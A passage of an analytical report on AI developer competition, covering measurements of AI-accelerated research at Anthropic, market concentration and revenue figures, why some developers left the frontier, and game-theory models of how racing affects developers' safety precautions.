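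A return of 9% per point could still matter in a race. Compounded over an 8-point gap, it would make the leader's research about twice as productive as the follower's, if each used only its own models and they were otherwise equal. At 15%, it would be about three times as productive. A follower that could rent the leader's best model would lose none of this productivity, so the argument depends heavily on whether followers have access to that model.

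Acceleration may also stop. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will probably help more with some parts of model training than with others. For example, if the code that runs calculations on a chip is 50% efficient, perfect code could only double their speed. A leader that reached such a limit first might slow down while its followers kept improving.

Other limits come from the supply of chips, data and human judgement. AI might also become excellent at optimising algorithms, where it is easy to check whether a change worked, without improving as quickly at other work. The leader could then keep improving its test scores without gaining the broad power that a decisive advantage requires. Revenue could strengthen the feedback, however, because a company with better models earns more and can buy more computing power for the next ones.

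### What Anthropic and METR have measured

Anthropic, which has published the most about how AI speeds up its own research, reported in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who led it.

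Even if Claude did that 26% of the work instantly, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74) if the rest took as long as before. A much larger speed-up would require AI to help with the work that people still lead. Anthropic said in September that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI.

Anthropic was already close to the threshold in August, when it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the same report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

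METR's larger study used internal data and about 15 staff interviews over 11 weeks to compare Anthropic's recent progress with its pace between March 2024 and October 2025. Several figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace compared with earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR) |
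| Test scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Test scores of models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The last row matters most for dominance. At face value, Anthropic has accelerated more than the field as a whole, as it would in the early stages of a compounding lead. But METR says Anthropic's earlier scores may instead have been too low, which would exaggerate its improvement, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also had access to Anthropic's unreleased models, so if other companies have stronger models they haven't released, the rest of the field would look slower than it is.

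METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but thinks other factors played a large role when the speed-up began in late 2025. Employees who used the best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, yet the models improved only twice as fast as before. Part of the difference may be time spent waiting for experiments, and part may be that employees exaggerated their gains.

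The study found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. METR is not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports disagreements within METR's team, which outsiders cannot settle without the evidence that Anthropic removed.

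Anthropic has since changed its assessment. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company's threshold requires both that it observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and that automation be a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the study, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that Anthropic based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. On 9 November, it had judged that Mythos 5.2 probably did not meet the threshold by itself.

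These findings make the first two steps of the argument much more plausible than they were in the summer, but they do not show that the acceleration will continue. AI could double the pace of research only once, after which progress would be faster but no longer accelerating. Cotra calculates that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would be less than a year away if the acceleration compounded, but calls this a naive extrapolation. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's projection that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027. That projection assumes that a trend based on a few months of data will continue.

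### How to recognise a compounding lead

If a lead is compounding, several rivals should fall further behind, measured in months, over several releases. A growing gap in points would not be enough to show this, because faster progress across the whole industry would also produce one. A longer lag at Chinese developers alone would not be enough either, because chip controls and safeguards against distillation could explain it. Google, OpenAI and Meta are therefore the most informative rivals, since they can buy the same chips as Anthropic.

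A lag is usually measured as the time since the leader reached the follower's current level, which would understate this kind of lead at first. If a follower is six months behind when the leader alone doubles its pace, the measured lag a year later will be nine months. But if the follower continues at its old pace, it will need another 18 months to reach the level the leader has reached by then.

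Internal data would give an earlier warning if it showed Anthropic's pace continuing to rise with each new model, by more than its rivals' and without faster growth in compute or staff. METR's study covered only Anthropic. Similar access to OpenAI and Google would show whether one company is pulling away from the rest or several are accelerating together. If several are, second-tier developers could fall far behind in power while the leaders still compete for first place.

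Public rankings do not yet show that Anthropic has pulled away from its closest American rivals. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to top Artificial Analysis's index in November. Google had therefore led Anthropic's public models during the period when METR believes Anthropic was improving at twice its earlier pace. The ranking did not include models Anthropic was keeping for itself.

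## Which developers have given up the frontier, and how do the rest stay in business?

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is clearer in sales than in test scores. Both companies publish a run rate, which projects recent sales over a full year. Anthropic's reached about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, up from $71 billion a month earlier, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. OpenAI's was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier, according to unnamed people cited in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

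In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI had a much higher run rate of nearly $70 billion, also citing unnamed sources. The lower figure fits better with OpenAI's revenue. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) puts revenue at $10 billion for July to September, an average annual rate of $40 billion. A growing company could plausibly end such a quarter at a run rate of $50 billion, but reaching $70 billion would have required extraordinary growth in the final few weeks.

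No other independent developer sells nearly as much.

| Developer | Annualised revenue | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $81 billion | End of October 2026 | Company filing, unaudited run rate |
| OpenAI | $50 billion | End of November 2026 | Unnamed sources, unaudited run rate |
| Mistral (France) | Over $400 million | Early 2026 | Company claim, unaudited run rate |
| Cohere (Canada) | $240 million | End of 2025 | Company claim, unaudited run rate |
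| MiniMax (China) | $71 million | January–September 2025 | Reported revenue, scaled up to a year |
| Z.ai (China) | $54 million | January–June 2025 | Reported revenue, scaled up to a year |

The Chinese figures are more than a year old, and both companies have probably grown a lot since. Even if each now had ten times the revenue, their combined total would be under 2% of Anthropic's.

OpenAI and Anthropic also count revenue differently. Cloud companies that resell Claude keep a share of the price, which Anthropic records as a marketing cost, so its revenue apparently includes the resellers' share. Based on Tom's Hardware's figures, partner fees and marketing together equaled about 19% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Even after subtracting all of that, Anthropic's run rate would be about $66 billion, well ahead of OpenAI's.

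### How concentrated is the market?

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of every company's squared percentage market share. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and five equal companies score 5 × 20², or 2,000. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

The six developers in the table score about 5,220. Anthropic has 61.5% of their combined revenue and OpenAI has 37.9%, so the other four barely affect the result. The bigger problem is that the table leaves out Google, Meta, Alibaba, ByteDance and SpaceX, which do not publish comparable figures for their AI models. We can still test how much they might change the score.

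| Companies included | Index |
|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI only, by run rate | 5,280 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI only, by third-quarter revenue | 5,330 |
| The two leaders and ten others with $2 billion each | 3,990 |
| The two leaders and one more company as large as OpenAI | 3,530 |

The market is highly concentrated in every case. But the index describes one moment and would be the same if OpenAI and Anthropic swapped places, so it cannot show that Anthropic overtook OpenAI only this year. It also treats Google and Anthropic as independent, although Google owns part of Anthropic.

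Concentration also depends on whether we measure spending or use. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* (2026) gives both for Vercel, a platform through which software developers send requests to many different models. In August, open models processed more than half of the text on Vercel, up from 13% in April. Yet Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the spending, so the followers' open models together received at most a little over a third.

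### The price of keeping up

In the spring, Second Thoughts counted only five companies that had been able to spend the billions of dollars a leading model requires: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The cost has risen quickly since then. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses for the first nine months of 2026 were $14.4 billion higher than a year earlier, an increase of 329%. That implies a total of about $18.8 billion. Since the company spent $8.95 billion in the first half, it must have spent almost $10 billion in the third quarter.

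That is more than $100 million a day. At its 2025 rate, MiniMax spends as much on compute in a year as Anthropic does in a little over two days.

Anthropic can afford this for now. Its operating loss was only $567 million in the third quarter, and in November it raised $81.3 billion in the largest ever initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. SpaceX had set the previous record of $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). By thezvi's count, Anthropic had already raised $141 billion by the end of June and still held $131 billion. But it has promised to pay $70.7 billion in the twelve months from the end of September, which is 87% of its October run rate.

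OpenAI is in a harder position. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, so it lost more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue. OpenAI says it had over $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. That would cover about three years of losses at the same rate, but OpenAI has also committed to spending around $750 billion on computing by the end of the decade.

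Second place in AI is therefore not yet profitable. OpenAI can stay in the race because investors expect profits later, though they have become more cautious. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI recently reduced the size of its latest funding round and the valuation it sought. Investors still valued the company at $1.25 trillion. A follower with that much support can keep competing for years after a company that depended on its own profits would have quit.

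### Who left, and the reasons they gave

Developers with less money have already left the frontier. Three of the best-known departures happened within five months in 2024, when larger companies hired the founders of Inflection, Adept and Character.AI.

| Developer | Date | What happened | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection (US) | March 2024 | Microsoft hired two founders and most of the staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million | It would build custom models for businesses |
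| Adept (US) | June 2024 | Amazon hired the chief executive and much of the team | Training general models would have meant constant fundraising |
| Character.AI (US) | August 2024 | Google rehired the two founders and licensed the technology, reportedly for about $2.7 billion | Other developers' models had become a good alternative to its own |
| Aleph Alpha (Germany) | September 2024 | It turned from competing on language models to software that helps companies and governments use AI | A European language model was not enough of a business |
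| 01.AI (China) | January 2025 | It stopped training very large models, and some of its staff moved to a joint laboratory with Alibaba | Only the largest companies could afford them |
| xAI (US) | February 2026 | SpaceX bought it | AI would eventually need data centres in space |

Of the developers that gave up the frontier, Inflection is the most likely to have been discouraged by a leader. It had raised $1.3 billion less than a year before its deal with Microsoft, so it had not simply run out of money. Less than two weeks before the deal, it also claimed that its newest model performed almost as well as GPT-4. But few people used its chatbot. Britain's competition authority cleared the deal partly because Inflection had been unable to build and keep an audience. ChatGPT's lead in users seems to have mattered more than GPT-4's lead in capability.

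Money better explains why Adept and 01.AI gave up the frontier, because both cited the cost of training. Adept wanted to build software agents, and raising money for general models was a distraction. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI, kept his company in business by helping other businesses use models from other developers, including DeepSeek. Aleph Alpha gave up the frontier because of both cost and competition, since it could have kept training models but did not expect customers to pay enough for them.

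Character.AI is different because it already had millions of users. It needed a model good enough to play fictional characters, and by 2024 it could get one from other developers. It quit because their progress had made its own research unnecessary, not because they had beaten it. A company like this can stop developing models without leaving its market.

Lack of money and a rival's lead are hard to separate as reasons for leaving the frontier, however, because the leaders' spending determines how much it costs to keep up. Adept could have afforded what it cost to train a leading model in 2020, but by 2024 it would have needed far more money to be equally competitive. A company may therefore truthfully say it left for lack of money, even if it ran short because a rival's progress had raised the cost of competing.

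### Why leaving can pay

The condition for staying in a race, given at the beginning, holds only if quitting earns nothing. These deals show that quitting can earn a great deal. If a buyer makes an offer for a company's staff or technology, the company should keep competing only if it expects to profit more from that than from accepting the offer.

In the earlier contest for a prize of 100, the follower expected a profit of 6.25 and the leader expected 56.25. Without a rival, the leader could win with almost no effort and keep nearly all 100, so it would pay up to about 43.75 to buy out the follower. The follower would accept anything above 6.25, so it could earn much more by selling itself than by competing.

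Real buyers also want a developer's staff. Microsoft, Amazon and Google were trying to strengthen their own AI work, and none could eliminate all its competitors by buying one of them. But the prospect of a sale can still draw developers into the race, because investors may fund one that is unlikely to win if they expect a larger company to buy it later. A lead can therefore encourage some developers to leave and others to enter.

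### Entry during the longest lead

Developers gave up the frontier after GPT-4 lost first place, which it had held from March 2023 to February 2024. Inflection left in March 2024, and the other departures followed while the lead was changing hands every few months. Mistral, Moonshot, DeepSeek, xAI and 01.AI all started in 2023. This timing is the opposite of what we would expect if large leads drove developers away.

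OpenAI's success may still have discouraged some of these companies, since a start-up that raised money in 2023 might not have had to give up until 2024 or 2025. But GPT-4 also showed that a valuable product was possible, and investors became eager to fund imitators. The evidence fits a race in which one company's success first attracts rivals and the cost of keeping up later forces some of them out.

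xAI does not really belong with the departures, because it went on developing its Grok models inside SpaceX. The purchase gave an expensive AI developer access to a much larger company's money. Handing data centre capacity to Anthropic was nevertheless a retreat of another kind. According to Second Thoughts, xAI was losing important staff and could not make use of the capacity itself. If a follower has chips but no popular model, its best customer may be the leader.

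### Restarts and new entrants

Meta's recovery shows the risk of assuming that a rich developer that falls behind will stay behind. After its Llama 4 models disappointed in 2025, Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new laboratory. In the spring of 2026, Second Thoughts still saw no obvious reason to think that Meta would ever produce a leading general-purpose model. By late November, however, Meta's new Muse models had moved it ahead of the best Chinese developer on Artificial Analysis's index and into fourth place on Arena.

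Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars, is another follower with income from elsewhere. Its MiMo V2.5 Pro was one of the two best open-weight models in April. MiMo did not need to earn back its cost immediately, because a good model could also improve the products Xiaomi already sold.

Thinking Machines had no such business. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded it in 2025 and raised about $2 billion before it released a product. It now makes the Inkling models. Inkling 2 Mini is a small model, so its low score is weak evidence of the best that Thinking Machines can do, but the company is not yet competing for first place.

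Mistral has also stayed in the frontier race and continued its main series with Mistral Large 4. It has far less money than Meta or Xiaomi and depends more on customers who want a European supplier.

Of these four companies, only Meta has come close to the frontier this year. The others have joined or remained in the second tier, where a developer can survive on a much smaller budget. New entrants are therefore evidence that the leaders have not deterred everyone from training models, but weaker evidence that anyone can still compete for first place.

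### Selling cheaply and giving models away

Followers most often win business by charging less. At the July task costs given earlier, a company with a million tasks would pay $40,000 to use DeepSeek's most capable model, $950,000 for Kimi K3 or $2.75 million for Claude Fable. Fable could still be the best value where failures are expensive if it completed more tasks correctly, but few companies need it for every task. Mint reports that companies struggling with rising AI bills increasingly used cheap Chinese open-weight models for some of their work.

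Hindustan Times describes the same change on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. In May 2026, the leading American and Chinese developers processed about equal amounts of text there. In June, American use rose by two-thirds and Chinese use tripled, which raised the Chinese share of the two groups' combined use from about 50% to about 64%.

OpenRouter is not typical of the market. Its customers want to compare models and can switch easily, while many businesses buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI. Its figures also measure the amount of text, not sales, which makes cheap models look more important. But the figures do show that followers can quickly take work from the leaders where switching is easy.

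Chinese developers keep prices low partly through efficient designs. Many use a "mixture of experts", a model divided into parts so that only some of them work on each piece of text. This lets a model have many parameters but use less computing power than if all of them were active.

Competition between cloud companies lowers prices further. Anyone with suitable hardware can sell access to an open-weight model without paying for the research behind it. DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) for its V4 Flash model, while the cheapest outside provider charged $0.18 for the same model, or 36% less.

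A developer can still gain from publishing its model's parameters. Alibaba has a large cloud business, so it earns money when customers run its free models on its servers. A start-up may use a free model to become well known and then charge companies for technical help or a more convenient service. Businesses also take less risk in adopting an unfamiliar developer's model if they could keep running it even if the developer closed. These benefits might not bring in enough income to train the next model, so publishing parameters suits a company with other income better than one that depends on model sales.

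### Customers who want control

The American government gave followers an unexpected advantage in 2026 when it tried to restrict Claude Fable to American citizens and the model became unavailable everywhere for three weeks. According to Hindustan Times, many companies then examined how much they depended on a single developer and began to test open-weight models. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can keep using it even if its supplier or a foreign government objects.

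Mistral and Cohere give customers control over their data by installing models on the customers' own equipment. This suits banks, armed forces and hospitals, which may refuse to send private information to another company's servers. These customers don't choose a model on test scores alone, because their rules may forbid them from using a stronger one.

Access to Chinese models may be less dependable than it seems. China's government is reportedly considering limits on foreigners' access to Chinese technology, including downloads of open-weight models. Foreign companies could keep the models they had already downloaded but might not get the next version. That would help American developers and Mistral.

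Governments may pay extra to keep a domestic supplier in business, and a developer with that support can survive without being competitive elsewhere. The French armed forces, for example, have an agreement with Mistral.

### Specialised products and captive users

Customers also stay with products that fit the way they work. Semafor's *The investment banking AI push is a rising tide* (2026) reports on Rogo, which uses models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others in its software for investment banks. One banker said that OpenAI might release a better product, but his firm's employees already relied on Rogo. Dozens of former bankers work with Rogo's customers, and OpenAI has hired more than 100 former bankers to train its financial products.

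Rogo buys its models, so it is not a second-tier developer in the sense used earlier. Its experience suggests that a developer could survive by making a specialised product and might not need to train a model for it. Character.AI reached a similar conclusion. Specialising can therefore keep a developer in business while taking it out of the race.

The leaders have specialised products too. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) credits Claude Code with 54% of the market for AI programming tools among large companies. Customers have built it into the systems that test their software and check that the code follows company rules. Replacing it would mean changing those systems, so PitchBook expects these customers to stay even after a rival's model does better on benchmarks. If that is right, a follower has to beat the leader by enough to justify the work of switching.

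Other developers can reach people through products they already use. Meta can put its models in WhatsApp and Instagram, xAI can put Grok in the social network X, and Xiaomi can put MiMo in its phones. This saves them the cost of finding customers, but it does not make anyone prefer the model. Google has Search, Android and Gmail, yet fewer than 1% of programmers in an informal survey cited by Second Thoughts preferred Gemini. Some Google engineers reportedly threatened to leave if they could not use Claude.

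A parent company with other income can help a developer survive such failures. Google and Meta earn money from advertising, Alibaba from online shopping and cloud computing, and Xiaomi from phones. They can keep losing money on AI as long as their owners accept it. Moonshot, MiniMax and Mistral have to persuade investors to put in more money, so a bad year is much more dangerous for them.

### Do followers fight the leaders or one another?

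China's price war of May 2024 was mainly among followers. DeepSeek released its V2 model at a very low price, and Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and Tencent soon cut their prices or made some models free. OpenAI did not offer its services in China, so these companies were mostly taking customers from one another. Lee of 01.AI warned that such price cuts would hurt everyone involved, and eight months later his company stopped training very large models.

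New releases also come in quick succession. Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Three days later, Alibaba previewed a Qwen model that it called second only to Fable, implying that it was better than K3. Alibaba may have planned the date well before K3 came out, but the two companies were clearly competing to be the best alternative to the American leaders.

Followers copy one another more openly than they copy the leaders. Moonshot built Kimi K2 on a design much like DeepSeek V3's, and Z.ai's GLM-5 adopted a DeepSeek method for handling long texts with less computation. DeepSeek had published both, so the copying was legitimate. It saved DeepSeek's rivals time and left DeepSeek with only a brief advantage from its efficiency.

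They also poach one another's staff. Xiaomi hired Luo Fuli, who had worked on DeepSeek's models, for its MiMo team. Meta hired a co-founder of Thinking Machines in 2025, and OpenAI rehired two others in January 2026. Meta also tried to recruit from the leading developers. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta was offering his employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Small developers cannot match such offers, and losing a few people can cripple a young laboratory.

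Price differences show why a second-tier developer might worry more about other followers. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 cost about a third as much per task as Fable but almost 24 times as much as DeepSeek's best model. Moonshot could attract customers who found Fable too expensive, but could lose them to DeepSeek if a weaker model was good enough for them. Improvements at DeepSeek and price cuts by the leaders both threatened K3.

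Smaller developers take work from the leaders, as the growth of open models on Vercel shows. But in the market for cheap models, their closest rivals are one another. Competition among them mostly sets their prices, because a customer who has decided against Claude can choose between several similar alternatives.

### What if the leaders cut their prices?

The leaders have begun to compete on price too. Morningstar, an investment research company, estimates that the price of processing a fixed amount of text at the same level of performance fell by 97% between the end of 2024 and November 2026, from $17 to $0.50. Hürriyet Daily News reports that OpenAI cut the price of one of its main models by 80% in July and that Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September. In October, OpenAI introduced GPT-6.1 Terra for routine work such as processing invoices, at half the price of two of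 its other models.

OpenAI responded to Anthropic's success by competing harder. It cut prices, concentrated on tools for programmers and office workers, and began selling ads in ChatGPT. Its revenue grew nearly 50% in the third quarter. Growth later slowed, which the people cited by Hindustan Times largely blame on the weak debut of GPT-6.2. Their account suggests that low prices could not make up for a disappointing product.

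Anthropic could cut its prices much further. In the first half of 2026, it kept about 85 cents of every dollar of revenue after paying to run Claude for customers. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. If Anthropic halved its prices to match and its running costs stayed the same, it would still keep about 70 cents of each dollar before paying for marketing and research. A follower that competes only on price depends on the leader deciding not to match its prices.

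Anthropic has probably avoided competing on price partly because it is short of computing power. According to Tom's Hardware, the company says that customers have consistently wanted more computing than it could supply. Lower prices would bring in more customers than it could serve. As the chips it has ordered arrive, it will have more reason to sell the added capacity at lower prices. Five of its largest contracts would cost an estimated $103 billion a year on average once suppliers have delivered everything, and Anthropic must pay for much of that capacity whether or not it sells it. If it does cut prices, second-tier developers could face their most serious price competition yet.

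### One frontier company, two or many?

The argument that only two developers will stay at the frontier is that success attracts more success. Second Thoughts expects OpenAI and Anthropic to keep overtaking each other while everyone else struggles to catch up. A strong product brings in customers, investment and talented staff, which help the company make the next one. Anthropic's record share sale and OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation fit this account. If AI research also becomes self-reinforcing, as Anthropic expects, only one company might eventually remain at the frontier.

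Economists have another reason to expect few survivors. John Sutton argued in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) that a growing market need not support more companies if companies can attract customers by spending more on quality. Suppose customers' payments leave $100 billion a year for research and staying at the frontier costs each company $40 billion, so the market can support two. If the market doubles and the cost stays the same, it can support five. But if the companies respond by doubling their research spending, each needs $80 billion and the market can still support only two.

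Anthropic's accounts give mixed support to this idea. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, its revenue grew 14-fold and its research spending about fivefold, so the market was growing faster than the cost of competing in it. But in the third quarter of 2026, compute spending was more than twice the quarterly average for the first half, while revenue rose only 47% from the second quarter. If that continues, competing at the frontier will become harder to afford even as the market grows.

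The main argument that the market can support many developers comes from Anthropic, which warned investors that "the degree of differentiation among advanced AI models may narrow", meaning that customers might see its models as interchangeable with others. Many customers already use several models and choose the cheapest one that can do each task. Meta's recovery and Google's repeated returns to the top of the rankings also suggest that a rich company can fall behind and come back.

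The two sides disagree partly about how quickly customers respond to a better model. PitchBook estimates that an advantage on tests loses half its value in six to twelve months, but it expects switching costs to last. More than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, however, came from models less than six months old. Customers evidently move quickly to new models, but this figure does not show how many would have left Anthropic without them, because even loyal customers would produce this pattern if they upgraded automatically.

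It seems more likely that two or three companies with their own AI revenue, plus Google and perhaps Meta, will remain at the frontier than that only one will. Google can pay for frontier research from its other businesses, and OpenAI has enough money to continue for some years. Many more developers can stay in business by selling models that are cheaper, easier to control or built into other products, though price cuts by the leaders could force some to stop training their own. OpenAI plans to go public in 2027, which will show whether investors still want to fund a second independent frontier company while it loses so much money.

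## Does falling behind make a developer take more risks?

A company in a patent race chooses how hard to work, but a company or government racing to build a dangerous technology also chooses how careful to be. It may gain a month on its rivals by skipping a month of safety tests, but if the product then causes a disaster, the rivals and everyone else may suffer too. Researchers have built several models of such races and reached different conclusions about whether a wide gap between competitors makes a disaster more or less likely.

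### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out the best-known of these models. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, and its safety level is the chance that the AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, the result is a disaster for everyone.

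A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 minus its *enmity*, which measures how much it minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, which differ by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the follower could overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.4. The follower would then have an almost 40% chance of a success worth 1, for an expected value of about 0.4. Letting the leader win would give the follower a 60% chance of an outcome worth 0.5, for an expected value of 0.3, so it would overtake.

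If the leader instead chose 0.4, the follower would have to go below 0.2 to win. It would then expect slightly less than 0.2, while letting the leader win is worth exactly 0.2 (40% of 0.5). The follower has nothing to gain, so the leader can safely stay at 0.4. The chance of disaster is therefore 60%. In general,

leader's safety = gap / enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

| Gap in capability | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 |
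|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% |

The more capable team always wins here, so the follower never causes the disaster itself, but it makes one more likely when it comes close enough to make the leader careless. On this account, a dominant developer is good for safety because it can take every precaution and still win.

More competitors raise the chance of disaster, since the second-best of many teams is usually close to the best. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 0.5, the average chance is about 42% with two teams and 67% with five.

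### When should rivals know where they stand?

Those figures assume that each team knows how capable the others are. If each of two teams knows only its own capability, its safety level becomes its capability divided by (1 + enmity). At an enmity of 0.5, a team with a capability of 0.9 chooses a safety level of 0.6, while one with 0.3 chooses 0.2. The weaker team expects to be behind and takes more risk to make up for it. Falling behind does make a team reckless in this version, though the team is reacting to its guess about its position.

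Armstrong and colleagues compared both cases with a third, in which teams don't even know their own capability. The table applies their formulas to two teams. Where capabilities vary more widely, skill matters more relative to cutting corners.

| Capabilities range from | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
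| 0 to 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0 to 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0 to 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The race is always safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals', because a team that might already be ahead has less reason to take risks. The other two columns are harder to rank. When capabilities are secret, the danger comes from a weak team winning, which happens only if its rival is weak too. The danger when capabilities are public comes from teams finding that they are closely matched.

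Real races also involve luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extended the model so that the team with the higher score only has a better chance of winning. If its score is higher by *d*, it wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × *d*)).

The parameter *m* is the decisiveness of the race. With an advantage of 0.2, a team wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1, 77% if *m* is 6, and more than 99% if *m* is 30. A more decisive race is usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to change who wins.

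Decisiveness (*m*) also affects whether openness helps. In an example with an enmity of 0.9, publishing capabilities raises the risk when *m* is above 6 and lowers it when *m* is below 6. When *m* is low, luck matters a lot, so two close rivals gain little from cutting corners, and a team that learns it is far behind has one less reason to gamble. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology develops from an existing one. That describes much of AI, so public rankings would do some harm as well as good. But nobody has measured *m* for AI, so we can't tell from the model whether developers should reveal more.

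The missile race of the 1950s shows how much beliefs about who is ahead can matter. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and by 1957 the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by rapidly building more missiles. When it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, so it had acted like a desperate follower while in the lead. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built six nuclear weapons without setting off a race, because its rivals did not know how far behind they were.

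Emery-Xu and his co-authors offer these cases as illustrations, and the cases are weak tests. A country that builds more missiles is not necessarily developing them carelessly. Each case also has other explanations, such as South Africa's isolation and the rivalry between American armed services.

The model's other extension fits AI better. In the original model, only the winner's precautions matter, but a losing developer can also cause an accident while training or testing its model. If both teams' precautions matter equally, each has less reason to be careful, because it shares the benefit of its care with its rival. At an enmity of 0.9, in the version where no team knows any team's capability, safety falls to 55% of its earlier level unless it started at the maximum. A leader with a large advantage might be very careful and still be harmed by a follower's accident.

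### The follower that gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives the follower a more active role. The paper is a preliminary draft, although the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, has published its abstract. In its model, two states gradually learn about a technology. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. Either state might win, and either might cause a disaster that harms both.

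A follower that waits may lose before it catches up. Consider a simplified version of its choice, in which waiting means certain defeat. The follower can deploy at once, with a chance *p* of winning and a chance *q* of causing a disaster. If neither happens, it loses anyway. It should gamble if

enmity × (*p* + *q*) > *q*.

The table gives three examples in which deploying carries an 11% chance of disaster.

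| Follower | Enmity | Chance of winning by deploying now | Left side of the condition | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable and hostile | 0.8 | 10% | 0.168 | Gamble |
| Hostile but too far behind | 0.8 | 2% | 0.104 | Hold back |
| Capable but less hostile | 0.3 | 10% | 0.063 | Hold back |

A state that has fallen behind takes more risks only if it is both capable of winning and hostile to its rival. A state with little chance of winning gives up, because competing would add to the risk of a disaster for almost no benefit, and one that could live with its rival's victory has too little to gain from taking more risks.

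If the dangerous follower catches up, it can become more careful. In one of the draft's examples, a state that deploys its best technology runs an 11% risk of disaster, but once it has learned more, it can deploy something equally powerful at a 1% risk. A follower that has caught up also no longer needs a desperate move to have a good chance of winning. A close race can therefore be safer than one with a clear leader, which reverses the conclusion of *Racing to the Precipice*.

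The two models disagree because they differ in who can cause a disaster. In the earlier one, the less capable team cannot win, so only the leader's carelessness matters. In the later one, the follower can deploy first and cause the disaster. A leader that expects this may also rush, to finish before the follower does. The later model seems closer to AI, where a follower can release a product at any time. But it assumes that a technology eventually becomes completely safe, which gives both sides a strong reason to wait. Stafford and colleagues found similar results when they dropped that assumption.

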